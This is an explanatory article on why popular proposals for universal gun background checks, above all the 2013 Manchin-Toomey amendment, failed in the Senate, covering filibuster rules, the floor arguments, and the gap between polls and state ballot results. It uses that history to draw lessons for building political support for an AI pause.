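# Why popular gun background checks failed in Congress, and what that suggests for an AI pause

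## What is a background check, and why does its failure in Congress need explaining?

In the United States, a background check on a gun buyer is a search of government records for anything that would make it illegal for that person to own a gun. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run one before selling to an ordinary customer, but most private sellers don't have to. Universal background checks would require nearly every gun buyer to pass one, including people who buy from private sellers. For more than two decades, polls have found that between 80 and 90 percent of Americans favor extending checks to private sales, according to The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence. Congress has never done so. The best-known attempt to extend checks to some private sales, the Manchin-Toomey amendment, failed in the Senate in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six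 staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut.

### What federal law requires

The Gun Control Act of 1968 sets out who may not have a gun. According to *U.S. Gun Policy* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, this includes people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with a record of commitment to a mental institution, and people convicted of domestic violence misdemeanors. In the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act of 1993, Congress called for a system to check buyers, and the FBI launched it in 1998 as the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, or NICS.

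A check starts when the buyer shows a dealer identification and fills out a federal form, attesting under criminal penalty to being the actual buyer and not being in a prohibited category. As the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS)* describes, the dealer then sends the details to NICS online or by phone, and the system searches federal, state, local, tribal and territorial records. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses the dealers, forbids them to hand over the gun until NICS has responded or the time allowed has run out, under its regulation *Sales or deliveries of firearms on and after November 30, 1998*. NICS has processed more than 500 million checks since 1998. The gun-control group Giffords, in *Background Check Procedures*, counts more than 5.2 million refusals since 1994. That would be about one refusal per hundred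 checks, though the two totals do not cover quite the same checks.

Whether a buyer must go through a check depends on whether the seller needs a license. The statute requires one for anyone "engaged in the business" of dealing in guns. In 1986, Congress defined this as repeatedly buying and reselling guns, chiefly for "livelihood and profit." The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 dropped the word livelihood, so a person who trades guns on the side, mainly to make money, now needs a license too. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) gives two examples. Someone who buys ten handguns of one model to resell at a profit, and starts selling them at a flea market three days later, is a dealer. A person who sells two guns from a personal collection, in two isolated transactions, is not a dealer, so the buyers go through no federal check.

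Nobody knows exactly how many guns change hands this way. Barack Obama said in 2013 that 60 percent of guns were bought through the check system, which would leave 40 percent outside it. Researchers at Northeastern University and Harvard published a lower figure in 2017, finding that 22 percent of gun owners who had acquired a gun in the previous two years had done so without a check. At least 22 states and the District of Columbia already require checks on some private sales. A federal universal requirement would in practice send private buyers and sellers to a licensed dealer, who would run the check. The latest House bill for such a requirement, the *Bipartisan Background Checks Act of 2025*, dates from June of that year.

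The Biden administration tried to narrow the gap without a new law. In April 2024 ATF issued a rule listing behavior that would mark a seller as a presumed dealer, such as repeatedly reselling guns within 30 days of buying them. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas threw out the whole rule (*Final Judgment*, 2026). Two months later the court refused to save parts of it. According to *Biden-Era "Engaged in the Business" Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026), published by the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group, the court found that ATF had conceded in its own filings that the rule "had one goal: universal background checks."

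Under the Trump administration, ATF no longer defends that goal and has proposed to repeal the presumptions. Knighton (2026), in *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision*, reported for a gun-rights website that the agency had appealed the Texas judgment to keep some lesser provisions, including guidance for dealers who are closing down. The replacement rule was still pending in October 2026. The same Texas court had found in 2024 that ATF could not use a regulation to regulate sellers whom Congress had left out. On that reading, only Congress can require universal checks nationwide.

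### How a bill passes the Senate

A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate both pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The Senate can pass a bill by a simple majority, but senators have to stop debating before they vote, and a minority can block the vote by refusing to stop, a tactic called the filibuster. The U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* traces the tactic to the chamber's first session in 1789, and for most of the following century a majority had no formal way to force a vote. In 1917 senators adopted a procedure for ending debate, called cloture, which required two-thirds of those voting. In 1975 they lowered the threshold to three-fifths of all senators, or 60 of the current 100.

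The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains how the Senate ends debate on a bill. Sixteen senators file a motion, and the Senate usually votes on it two session days later. The motion needs 60 votes however many senators are present, so an absence helps opponents as much as a no vote. Opponents can usually force this vote at least twice on the same bill, first on whether to take it up and then on the bill itself. The clerk records each senator's position by name in these roll-call votes, so any voter or lobbying group can look up how a senator voted.

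A senator can now filibuster a bill just by objecting, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, without giving the marathon speech most people picture. Then 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. Nominations and certain budget bills are exceptions and pass with a simple majority. These budget bills cover spending and taxes under strict limits, so a rule about who must run a records check would be hard to include in one.

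The sixty-vote threshold is not in the Constitution, and a simple majority of senators can remove it by setting a new precedent, a move known as the nuclear option. Mesa recounts that in March 2021 Chuck Schumer, then leading a Democratic majority, raised the possibility of scrapping the threshold if Republicans used it to stop a background-check bill or similar measures. In January 2022, he forced a vote on a narrower change, over voting rights, but two Democrats blocked it, including Joe Manchin, co-author of the 2013 background-check amendment.

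Republicans have also disagreed among themselves about the filibuster. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes how President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to scrap the sixty-vote threshold for an elections bill, but their leader, John Thune, lacked the votes to do it. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, will hold 56 seats from January, and are divided over the filibuster too. They will be four votes short of sixty, and Trump will keep his veto until January 2029.

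### Intensity, salience and related terms

Pollsters mostly count how many people favor a measure. Explaining what legislators do with that number takes a few more terms.

Issue intensity is how much a person cares about an issue, as shown by their willingness to vote, give money or take other action because of it. A gun owner who phones both his senators before a background-check vote has high intensity, and so does a bereaved parent who travels to Washington to lobby for the bill.

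Salience is how prominent an issue is in voters' minds compared with other issues at a given time. In April 2013, the month of the Senate vote, only 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that guns or gun control were the country's biggest problem. NRA-ILA (2013) cited this figure to argue that the outcome should not have surprised anyone.

Salience, which is an issue's prominence at a particular time, is easy to confuse with intensity, which is how strongly a person feels about the issue. A mass shooting can put guns at the top of the news for weeks, until the economy or health care crowds them out, while a committed gun owner may care as much as before throughout. The Trace notes that when Monmouth University pollsters asked voters to rank six issues, gun control came fourth in August 2018, half a year after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and lower in May 2022. Those rankings measure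 salience and cannot show whether any one voter's feelings about guns had changed.

A single-issue voter votes for or against a candidate because of one issue, like a lifelong Democrat who turns against her senator over one vote for a gun bill. An intense minority is a group that is smaller than the majority on an issue but cares about it much more. If nine in ten voters mildly favor background checks and the rest will work to defeat any senator who supports the checks, the rest are an intense minority. They need not all be single-issue voters, but politicians fear the group more if many of them are.

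Party polarization occurs when the two parties' politicians and voters move to opposite sides of an issue. If this happened on guns, rural Democrats who vote against gun bills and suburban Republicans who vote for them would disappear.

### The puzzle, and four candidate answers

Obama spoke in the White House Rose Garden on April 17, 2013, shortly after the amendment failed even though a majority of senators supported it. He said Americans were asking, "How can something have 90 percent support and yet not happen?" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2013). Social scientists had been asking a version of this question for decades. The economists Bouton, Conconi and colleagues trace the phrase "gun-control paradox" to work that Schuman and Presser published in 1978.

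Congress has limited time, and many popular ideas never reach a vote. The background check bill did reach one, in the aftermath of a massacre, with the president's support and two sponsors who had top ratings from the NRA. It would have extended a rule that already applied in every gun shop to gun shows and online sales. By Obama's figures, 80 percent of Republicans supported it, so a Republican senator could not easily claim that voters back home opposed it. If politicians want to be re-elected and voters reward those who agree with them, the bill should have passed comfortably. It failed, so at least one part of that reasoning must be wrong.

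One possible explanation is the intensity of the opposition. Obama blamed "an intense minority of gun owners" and senators' fear that these voters would come after them at the next election. He said his opponents were better organized and better financed, had been at it longer, and stayed focused on this one issue at election time. The gun lobby's money is largely part of this explanation, since donating is one way people act on what they care about.

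Another possibility, which Obama did not raise, is that majority support is softer than polls suggest. Some people who tell a pollster they favor background checks may oppose an actual measure once there is a campaign against it. They differ from supporters with low intensity, who favor the bill but do little about it. State ballot results give some reason to suspect that support is soft. In four states that voted on background-check measures between 2014 and 2016, support was at least 22 percentage points lower than national surveys had implied, according to an analysis by Nate Cohn of the New York Times that The Trace reports.

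The third possible explanation is party polarization. According to Obama, about 90 percent of Senate Democrats voted for the amendment and about 90 percent of Senate Republicans voted against it. A split that sharp suggests that senators may have been following their party, regardless of what their constituents thought of background checks.

The remaining possible explanation is the Senate's rules. The amendment would have passed under simple majority rule. Each state also has two senators regardless of population. Gallup noted that California, with about 12 percent of the country's population, has the same voting weight in the Senate as Wyoming, with about 0.2 percent. A national poll does not reflect this weighting, though Gallup added that the 2013 vote did not directly follow state population.

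These explanations can all be partly true, and they depend on one another. The sixty-vote threshold blocks a bill only when at least 41 senators decline to support it, so the rule alone cannot explain why so many did. But the explanations have different implications, so they can be tested. If fear of intense gun owners drives the votes, senators should become more cautious as their own elections approach. If polarization drives them, senators should vote with their party throughout their terms. If the filibuster is the main obstacle, similar bills should do much better in the House and in state legislatures, where they do not need sixty senators. If the majority's support is soft, background checks should do worse than polls suggest when citizens vote on them directly.

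The same uncertainty applies to the politics of an AI pause, which is a halt to developing more powerful AI systems, either for a fixed time or until safety conditions are met. Many people support a pause in polls, as they do background checks, but few choose candidates based on either. If background checks failed because too few voters would punish a no vote, supporters of a pause need to find or create such voters, and more polls showing broad approval will help them little. If the obstacle was polarization or the Senate's sixty-vote threshold, they would do better to keep the issue from dividing the parties and to look for allies in both.

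## What was in the Manchin-Toomey amendment, and how did it and similar bills fail?

### From Newtown to a compromise

A background check would not have stopped Adam Lanza, the gunman at Sandy Hook, because his mother had bought the guns legally. On December 14, 2012, he killed her and then drove to the school. Supporters of new gun laws acknowledged this limit of background checks. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat who wanted to ban assault weapons, told the Senate that she strongly favored universal checks but that they would not have prevented the massacre, according to the official transcript of the debate, the Congressional Record's *Safe Communities, Safe Schools Act of 2013* (2013).

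Background checks still became the center of the Senate's response. The Judiciary Committee held three hearings and four drafting sessions between January and March 2013, and Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, then introduced a bill that required a check for nearly every gun sale. Chuck Schumer of New York, who had written that part, told the Senate that of all the gun measures on offer, checks would do the most good and had the best chance of passing (Congressional Record, 2013).

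But Democrats and their independent allies held only 55 seats, so Schumer needed Republican votes, and few Republicans liked his text. Susan Collins of Maine, who later backed the compromise, objected that it would require a background check when a man sold a hunting rifle to his brother. She also thought the paperwork was burdensome.

Schumer first negotiated with Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican who wanted private sellers to check buyers without leaving a record of the sale. Under Coburn's plan, a buyer would use a phone or computer to get a certificate showing that he was not on the prohibited list, and the seller would confirm it with a PIN. The talks broke down because gun-control supporters wanted a record that police could use to trace a gun after a crime.

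Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania then worked out a narrower bill with Schumer and Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican. Manchin was a Democrat and a lifetime NRA member, and Toomey was a Republican with an A rating from the NRA. Manchin offered their text as an amendment on April 11, as the Congressional Record shows. That day the Senate voted 68 to 31 to take up Reid's bill, overcoming a first filibuster.

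### What the amendment would have changed

The amendment would have required a background check on the buyer when a private seller sold a gun at a gun show or after advertising it online or in a publication, according to *The Public Safety and Second Amendment Rights Protection Act*, a section-by-section summary from Senator Manchin's office. It defined a gun show as an event with more than 75 guns for sale. The buyer and seller would have gone to a licensed dealer, who would have run the check as if selling the gun from the dealer's own stock.

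The amendment would have left other private sales as they were. Without a check, someone could still sell a rifle to a neighbor if they hadn't advertised it, give or sell a gun to a relative, or lend one for a hunting trip. Buyers could use a concealed-carry permit instead of a new check, and states could ask to run a similar system of their own. So the Senate was voting on less than the universal background checks that news reports and politicians often spoke of.

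The amendment also dealt with missing records, since a check finds only what states and courts have reported. According to PolitiFact, Manchin's office cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, who should have failed his check but whose records were not in the system. The amendment would have authorized $100 million a year for four years to help states improve their records. States that fell behind would have lost 10 to 15 percent of a federal crime-fighting grant.

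The sponsors added several provisions for gun owners. The amendment would have let dealers sell handguns to residents of other states, and let active-duty troops buy guns in their home states as well as where they were stationed. Travelers would have had more protection from arrest when they carried a locked, unloaded gun through a state with stricter laws. Veterans would have had 30 days to appeal before the Department of Veterans Affairs reported them to the check system as mentally incompetent. Private sellers who used the new checks would have gained some protection from lawsuits.

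Some of these concessions would have loosened existing rules. At the time, a dealer could hand over a gun if the FBI had not finished the check within three business days. The amendment would have cut that limit to 48 hours, and then to 24 hours four years later, so some buyers whose records took longer to find would have got their guns sooner.

Existing law already banned a national gun registry. The amendment would have strengthened that ban with a prison sentence of up to 15 years for any official who misused sale records to build one. It would also have set up a commission of outside experts to study mass violence, including the role of guns, mental illness and the media.

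### The NRA's response

The NRA opposed the amendment and told senators that it would count the vote in its candidate ratings. It also warned its members that the bill would "criminalize the private transfer of firearms by honest citizens" and require lifelong friends, neighbors and some relatives to get the federal government's permission. Manchin read the warning out and called it a lie.

The warning described Schumer's original text much more accurately than the compromise. Under Manchin-Toomey, friends would have had to visit a dealer for a check only if one had advertised the gun and the other had answered the ad. The warning was therefore wrong about most sales between people who knew each other.

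The NRA had also changed its position. Manchin quoted its executive vice president, Wayne LaPierre, who told Congress in 1999 that mandatory instant checks for every gun sold at a gun show were reasonable. Manchin offered to fix whatever had since changed the group's mind, and pointed out that the amendment already addressed one of its complaints, that states were not submitting their records.

Manchin said he had taken the text to some of the most ardent gun-rights crowds in West Virginia, answered every question, and won nearly everyone over. Of those who still objected, he said, "That is a very small minority but, boy, can they talk." But Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican who had held meetings in all 67 of his state's counties since January, said his constituents were deeply concerned about any infringement of their gun rights. Both men heard from people who came to meetings about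 politics, who are likely to care more than the average voter.

### Why opponents said they voted no

Opponents repeatedly raised the fear of a gun registry. Licensed dealers keep a record of each sale, but the government has no list of who owns the guns already in private hands. If one owner sells to another without a check, investigators may not be able to tell that the sale happened. Charles Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, cited the deputy director of the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, who had written that universal checks would work only if combined with registration. Ted Cruz of Texas argued that once Congress required checks on private sales, it would face pressure to make the rule enforceable by finding out who owned which guns.

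Schumer asked Cruz on the Senate floor whether any federal agency had moved toward a registry in all the years dealers had been running checks. Cruz replied that nobody was currently proposing one, but that this bill would put the country on the path to it. Toomey and Manchin pointed to the 15-year prison term in their amendment for creating a registry.

That penalty was good reassurance for people who feared that officials would abuse the new law. It did less for people who worried about future laws, because a later Congress could repeal the ban. Grassley said gun-control groups had already made clear that they would push for wider checks if the amendment passed. On this view, it was no comfort that the compromise was modest, and no change to its wording could have fixed the problem.

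Opponents also complained about burdens on law-abiding people. Mike Enzi of Wyoming told of a man in Cheyenne who advertised a gun and found a buyer in Colorado, a former FBI agent with a concealed-carry permit. The buyer drove about 300 miles, and the two met at a gun store for a voluntary background check. They learned that the result would take five days. The seller had a similar gun at home, so they completed the sale there with that one. He then found out that he would have to pass a check himself to get the first gun back from the store.

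Cruz also worried about cost, noting that the District of Columbia charged $150 for a check. He had some basis, since the amendment barred the attorney general from capping the fee dealers could charge. Grassley objected that a seller who advertised in a church bulletin would need a check on the buyer. Manchin said a notice on a church bulletin board would not trigger one. Both may have been right, because a printed bulletin could count as a publication, unlike a bulletin board.

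Several opponents, including Enzi and Mike Johanns of Nebraska, directed some of their criticism at the broader text in Reid's bill. Johanns warned that under that text, an uncle would need FBI approval to give his niece a hunting rifle for her birthday. The compromise would have removed that requirement, but Johanns thought the legislation could not be fixed.

The opponents' other main argument was that the amendment would not prevent mass shootings. Grassley said that criminals did not submit to existing checks and would not submit to expanded ones, and that people who steal guns avoid checks entirely. Shelby expected criminals to avoid buying at gun shows or through advertisements. Manchin answered that the Newtown parents knew the bill would not have saved their own children and wanted it to save someone else's. Schumer said that existing checks had already stopped 1.7 million sales.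 Many prohibited people therefore do try to buy from dealers, though the figure doesn't measure how many of them later got a gun some other way.

Many Republicans wanted the government to enforce the laws it already had. Cruz said that more than 48,000 felons and fugitives had tried to buy guns illegally in 2010 and that the Justice Department had prosecuted 44 of them. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina described a woman whom a federal court had committed to a mental institution after she threatened the president. She later passed a check, bought a pistol and tried to fire it at a school in Charleston, but it did not go off. Graham wanted to repair the background check database before using it for more sales. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, a former prosecutor, agreed that the government should bring more cases but saw no reason to choose between enforcing the law and improving it. The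 amendment included money and penalties to get missing records added to the database.

### The vote of April 17, 2013

The Senate voted that afternoon, with Vice President Joe Biden presiding and relatives of shooting victims watching from the gallery. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* reports that in the previous 24 hours, President Obama had personally lobbied undecided senators and some who had declared against the amendment. So had Gabrielle Giffords, the former Arizona congresswoman who survived a shooting in 2011, and her husband, Mark Kelly. Senators had agreed that each amendment that day would need 60 votes.

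The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor of Manchin-Toomey. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97* lists 48 Democrats, 4 Republicans and 2 independents voting yes, and 41 Republicans and 5 Democrats voting no. One of those five Democrats was Reid, who supported the amendment but switched his vote to no because Senate rules don't let a senator on the losing side ask for the vote to be held again. He immediately filed a motion to reconsider. The amendment therefore had 55 supporters, and even if all five Democrats had voted yes, it would have been one vote short of the 60 it needed.

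The four Republicans in favor were Toomey, Collins, Kirk and John McCain of Arizona. Toomey told colleagues, "This isn't gun control, this is common sense." He argued that felons and people a court had found dangerously mentally ill had no right to own guns, so a background check that made it harder for them to buy one infringed nobody's rights. Collins said the compromise, unlike Schumer's text, exempted family gifts and truly private sales, and that she could not have supported it without the explicit ban on a registry.

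McCain had opposed assault weapons bans and, like Collins, would have voted against any registry. He called the checks reasonable and constitutional, conceded that they probably would not have prevented the recent shootings, and told the sponsors that they might lose but had done the right thing. Kirk had helped write the amendment and was the only Republican to vote that day for Feinstein's assault weapons ban, so gun-rights pressure influenced him less than it did most of his party.

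Four Democrats opposed the amendment on substance, Roll Call reported: Mark Pryor of Arkansas, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota, Mark Begich of Alaska and Max Baucus of Montana. None of them spoke against it on the floor that day before the vote. Heitkamp said afterwards that she had heard overwhelmingly from North Dakotans and had a duty to represent them. Begich told reporters that it was dangerous to make policy in an emotional moment. All four did vote for another gun bill, by Patrick Leahy and Collins, against gun trafficking and straw purchasing (buying a gun for someone who may not legally have one).

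They also voted for a Republican alternative from Grassley and Cruz. It offered more money for prosecutions and school safety and pressed states to submit mental health records, but it did not extend checks to any new sales. Its sponsors had released the text only that morning. Leahy dismissed it as a way for Republicans who feared the gun lobby to go home and say they had voted for something. The alternative got 52 votes, including nine from Democrats, and also failed.

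The sixty-vote requirement also stopped gun-rights measures that day. A proposal by John Cornyn of Texas to make states honor one another's concealed-carry permits won 57 votes, three more than background checks. The trafficking bill came closest, with 58, and Feinstein's ban got 40. The Senate approved two less contentious amendments the next day, on mental health and on the privacy of gun owners. Reid then set the bill aside and did not call up Manchin-Toomey again that year.

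### The attempts before and after

A similar measure had won a majority of senators before Manchin-Toomey did, and others have failed since. The table lists the main votes in Congress on extending checks to private sales.

| Date | Measure | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Senate amendment requiring checks at gun shows | 51–50 | Passed, but never became law |
| June 1999 | Weaker House bill on gun shows | 147–280 | Failed |
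| March 2004 | Senate amendment requiring checks at gun shows | 53–46 | Passed, but the Senate then rejected the bill it was part of |
| April 2013 | Manchin-Toomey amendment | 54–46 | Failed, needing 60 |
| December 2015 | Manchin-Toomey again | 48–50 | Failed, needing 60 |
| June 2016 | Senate amendment requiring checks on nearly all sales | 44–56 | Failed, needing 60 |
| February 2019 | House bill requiring checks on nearly all sales | 240–190 | Passed, but the Senate never voted on it |
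| March 2021 | House bill requiring checks on nearly all sales | 227–203 | Passed, but the Senate never voted on it |

The 1999 votes followed the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, where two students killed 13 people. Vice President Al Gore broke a tie to pass the Senate amendment, part of a larger bill on juvenile crime. A month later, the House weakened its own version by giving the FBI less time to finish checks at gun shows. Toomey, then a House member, recalled in 2013 that the NRA had endorsed the House bill and that he had voted for it. Many gun-control supporters voted against it because they thought it was too weak, and many gun-rights supporters voted against it because it was still gun control. The two chambers never agreed on a final text.

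In 2004 McCain and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, won a vote to attach gun-show checks to a bill that protected gun makers and dealers from lawsuits. The NRA badly wanted that bill but turned against it once senators added this and other gun-control measures. The Senate then voted it down 90 to 8. Reed said in the Congressional Record that the gun lobby gave up one of its top priorities to stop the amendments. The lobby got the protection from lawsuits a year later, without the background checks.

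The Senate's next votes also came soon after mass shootings. It rejected Manchin-Toomey again on December 3, 2015, the day after a shooting killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. In June 2016, eight days after a shooting killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, senators voted on a stricter proposal, closer to Schumer's original text, and it got fewer votes. Republicans had gained nine Senate seats in the 2014 elections, and the 2016 proposal was stricter than Manchin-Toomey, so the falling totals do not show that individual senators had turned against checks.

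In the House, where a simple majority is enough, bills requiring universal background checks passed in 2019 and 2021, after Democrats won control in the 2018 elections. Eight Republicans voted for the bill each time. Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate majority leader, did not bring the 2019 bill to the floor. The 2021 bill also stalled in the Senate, which Democrats controlled but without the 60 votes they needed. Congress passed a gun law in 2022, but it left most private sales without a check.

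Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, has introduced a background-check bill in every Congress since Sandy Hook, according to his office. He filed the latest with Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, in June 2025, and 204 members of Congress backed it. A full House needs 218 votes to pass a bill. That August, after a mass shooting in Manhattan, Thompson and two New York Democrats urged Republicans who represented people living or working in New York City to sign on together, his office announced.

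The bill was still with the House Judiciary Committee in June 2026, a year after its introduction, according to the U.S. Congress record. A related bill, the Background Check Expansion Act, is in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

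## Do nine in ten Americans really want expanded background checks?

In January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook shooting, 91 percent of Americans told Gallup that they would vote for a law requiring criminal background checks on all gun sales. The country has never held a national vote on the question, but four states voted on similar measures between 2014 and 2016. Three of the measures passed, one of them by less than one percentage point, and the fourth failed.

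### Support for the idea

Polls find high support for expanded background checks with almost any question wording. Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Senate Gun Vote* (2013) reports that Americans favored checks on private and gun-show sales by 83 to 15 percent in February 2013. Stanford Public Pulse's *Background Checks and Waiting Periods*, a review of nine national surveys from 2022 and 2023, puts support for universal checks between 79 and 92 percent. Quinnipiac University asked the same question in June 2022 and October 2023 and got 92 percent both times. Support was lowest, at 74 percent, when Fox News asked registered voters about an executive order requiring the checks.

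The Stanford review found no national poll questions on background checks from 2024 to 2026, so the newest figure comes from Arizona alone. In March 2026, 81 percent of voters there supported universal checks and 16 percent opposed them, according to OH Predictive Insights' *POLL* (2026).

Americans are much less keen on gun control in general. *Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban* (Brenan, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 56 percent wanted stricter laws on gun sales. *Why the assault weapons debate isn't going anywhere* (Burton and Radcliffe, 2026) reports an October 2026 Marist University poll in which 49 percent of registered voters gave higher priority to stricter gun laws and 46 percent to the right to own guns. Universal background checks would be a stricter law on gun sales. If these polls and the ones on background checks are both right, something like a quarter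 of Americans favor the checks without wanting stricter laws. They are probably the easiest supporters to lose once opponents call background checks gun control.

Most conservatives say they favor checks too. In mid-2023, Michael Anestis of Rutgers University and colleagues surveyed 7,529 adults in nine states. Universal background checks had the support of 86 percent of conservatives, 87 percent of moderates and 96 percent of liberals, according to Rutgers Health's *Conservatives Privately Support Several Firearm Policies, but Don't Publicly Demand Them*. Red-flag laws, which let a court temporarily take guns from someone it considers dangerous, had less support in each group, with 65 percent of conservatives in favor.

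The researchers wanted to know why so few of these conservatives demand such laws in public. If they were afraid of alienating the people around them, conservative supporters should have been less likely than other supporters to think their peers agreed with them. The survey showed no such difference. This counts against the idea that a large majority of conservatives support background checks but are afraid to say so, though asking people what their peers think is an indirect way to measure fear. Anestis guessed that many conservatives may instead give the policies a lower priority than liberals do.

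### Support for the bill

When Gallup surveyed the public again from April 22 to 25, 2013, the week after the Senate vote, 83 percent said they would vote for a law requiring background checks on all gun purchases. Gallup also reminded a random half of the sample that the Senate had just failed to pass a measure to expand checks, and asked whether it should have passed. Of that half, only 65 percent said yes and 29 percent said no, according to Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013).

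In the same survey, support was 18 points lower for the Senate's measure than for the general idea. The gap appeared among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and fewer than half of Republicans wanted the measure to pass. Gallup suggested that mentioning the Senate's decision may have made opposition seem more legitimate, and that people may have taken cues from their own party's leaders. Among those glad the measure had failed, 40 percent said it would violate the Second Amendment, 23 percent wanted the government to enforce existing laws, and 20 percent said criminals would find guns anyway. Republican senators had made similar arguments on the Senate floor.

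Pew found the public still more divided that week. It asked people how they felt about the defeat of what its report calls "gun control legislation that included background checks." About 47 percent were angry or disappointed, and 39 percent were relieved or very happy. Pew pointed out that this split looked more like public opinion on gun control in general than on background checks.

Pew also sorted the answers by how each state's senators had voted. In the 21 states where both senators voted yes, 51 percent of people were unhappy with the result and 38 percent were pleased. In the 16 states where both voted no, 37 percent were unhappy and 46 percent were pleased. The survey had only 1,002 respondents in total, so the nine-point lead in the second group is uncertain. But it suggests that many of the senators who voted no were much closer to opinion in their own states than the national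 polls on background checks imply.

### Support at the ballot box

In November 2016, Nevada and Maine voted on whether to require background checks for most private gun sales. Polls implied that 86 percent of Nevadans supported the idea, but the measure passed with only 50.45 percent of the vote. In Maine, polls implied 83 percent support, but the measure lost with 48.2 percent, even though its supporters had spent far more than its opponents.

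Washington had passed a similar measure in 2014. California's 2016 vote was on a broader gun measure that included background checks for people buying ammunition, so its result is less comparable. *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (Moore 2022) lists the expected and actual results that Nate Cohn of the New York Times compared. The last column of the table adds Hillary Clinton's share of the 2016 votes cast for either her or Donald Trump.

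| State and year | Support implied by polls | Vote for the measure | Clinton's two-party share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 2016 (ammunition) | 91% | 63% | 66% |
| Washington 2014 | 81% | 59% | 59% |
| Nevada 2016 | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Maine 2016 | 83% | 48% | 52% |

The polls implied that background checks were about as popular in Nevada as in Washington, and more popular in both states than any presidential candidate could expect to be. When people voted on background checks, support differed a lot between the states, along party lines. Cohn found that support tracked the presidential vote even at the county level.

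Red-flag laws have done better with voters. Washington approved one in 2016 with 69 percent of the vote. Maine approved one in November 2025 with more than 60 percent, two years after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston. In the survey by Anestis and colleagues, red-flag laws were less popular than background checks among conservatives, moderates and liberals, yet Maine passed the red-flag law and rejected background checks. The Lewiston shooting may explain much of that difference. A red-flag law also doesn't affect most gun owners, while a universal check affects anyone who buys or sells a gun privately.

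### Why large majorities shrink

Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw looked at whether other issues show the same gap by matching about 200 state ballot measures with polls on the same subjects. The measures go back to 1958, according to *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling — but there's a catch* (Morris 2021). Robinson, who works for Catalist, a voter-data firm that serves left-leaning groups, explained the study in an interview, *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022).

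Pollsters rarely ask the same question in every state, so the researchers estimated state opinion from national surveys, using a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. It first estimates how views on an issue vary with traits such as race, education and where people live. It then combines those estimates with census figures on how many people of each kind live in a state to estimate support there.

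The estimates had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with the actual votes, so they accounted for between a third and a half of the variation in results. That is far from perfect, but it is too strong to justify ignoring issue polls. Some gun-rights advocates would like to ignore them. NRA-ILA, for example, cites the referendum results as a reason to distrust surveys on gun policy in general.

The polls overstated support for very popular proposals from both the left and the right, so they didn't consistently favor liberals. Parental consent for abortion, a conservative proposal, polled well but did worse at the ballot box, much like background checks. Minimum-wage increases also got less support in votes than in polls, though they usually still passed. The gap between polls and votes was smaller on issues where the public was closely divided.

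Some of this shrinkage may be statistical. Sponsors choose proposals that look popular, and about nine in ten of the measures had majority support in the polls. Some of those polls will have overstated support by chance, so support in the actual votes should be lower on average even if nobody changes their mind. But chance errors can hardly explain Nevada's gap of about 35 points.

Morris also noted that polls often sample all adults, who tend to be a little more liberal than voters. This could explain part of the gap on guns. But it would also make conservative proposals do better at the ballot box than in polls, and the popular conservative proposals did worse.

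In *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) explain the difference mainly by status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. Pollsters usually ask people whether they like a policy, but voters on a ballot measure decide whether to change the law. The researchers tested this explanation in May 2022 by surveying about 6,000 people on background checks, marijuana, Medicaid expansion and parental consent for abortion. Some people got an ordinary poll question, some got a version that stressed the change from current law, and others got ballot-style wording.

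Robinson told Grossmann that stressing the change tended to reduce support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favor. On some issues, the ballot language also reduced support. But the effects were too small to explain the whole gap, and they did not always go in the predicted direction. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) proposes instead that uninformed voters respond more strongly to arguments against a measure than to arguments for it, because people generally give more weight to negative information. On this account, uninformed voters do not start out leaning toward no.

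If either account is right, any popular proposal to change the law, including an AI pause, will probably lose some support in a real vote. The size of that loss can vary widely. The Fulcrum reports that 86 percent of Maine voters approved a ban on foreign spending in their elections, after a survey had found 79 percent support nationwide. No group of voters like Maine's gun owners opposed that measure.

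### Would a national referendum have lost?

Cohn published his comparison in June 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. As The Dispatch's *The Sweep* quotes him, he argued that the usual theories of gun politics could not explain the poor results. A state ballot measure can't be filibustered, a committed gun owner's vote counts no more than anyone else's, and the gun lobby had less money than its opponents. Background checks still did about as well as Clinton or slightly worse, which suggested to Cohn that a national referendum would have lost.

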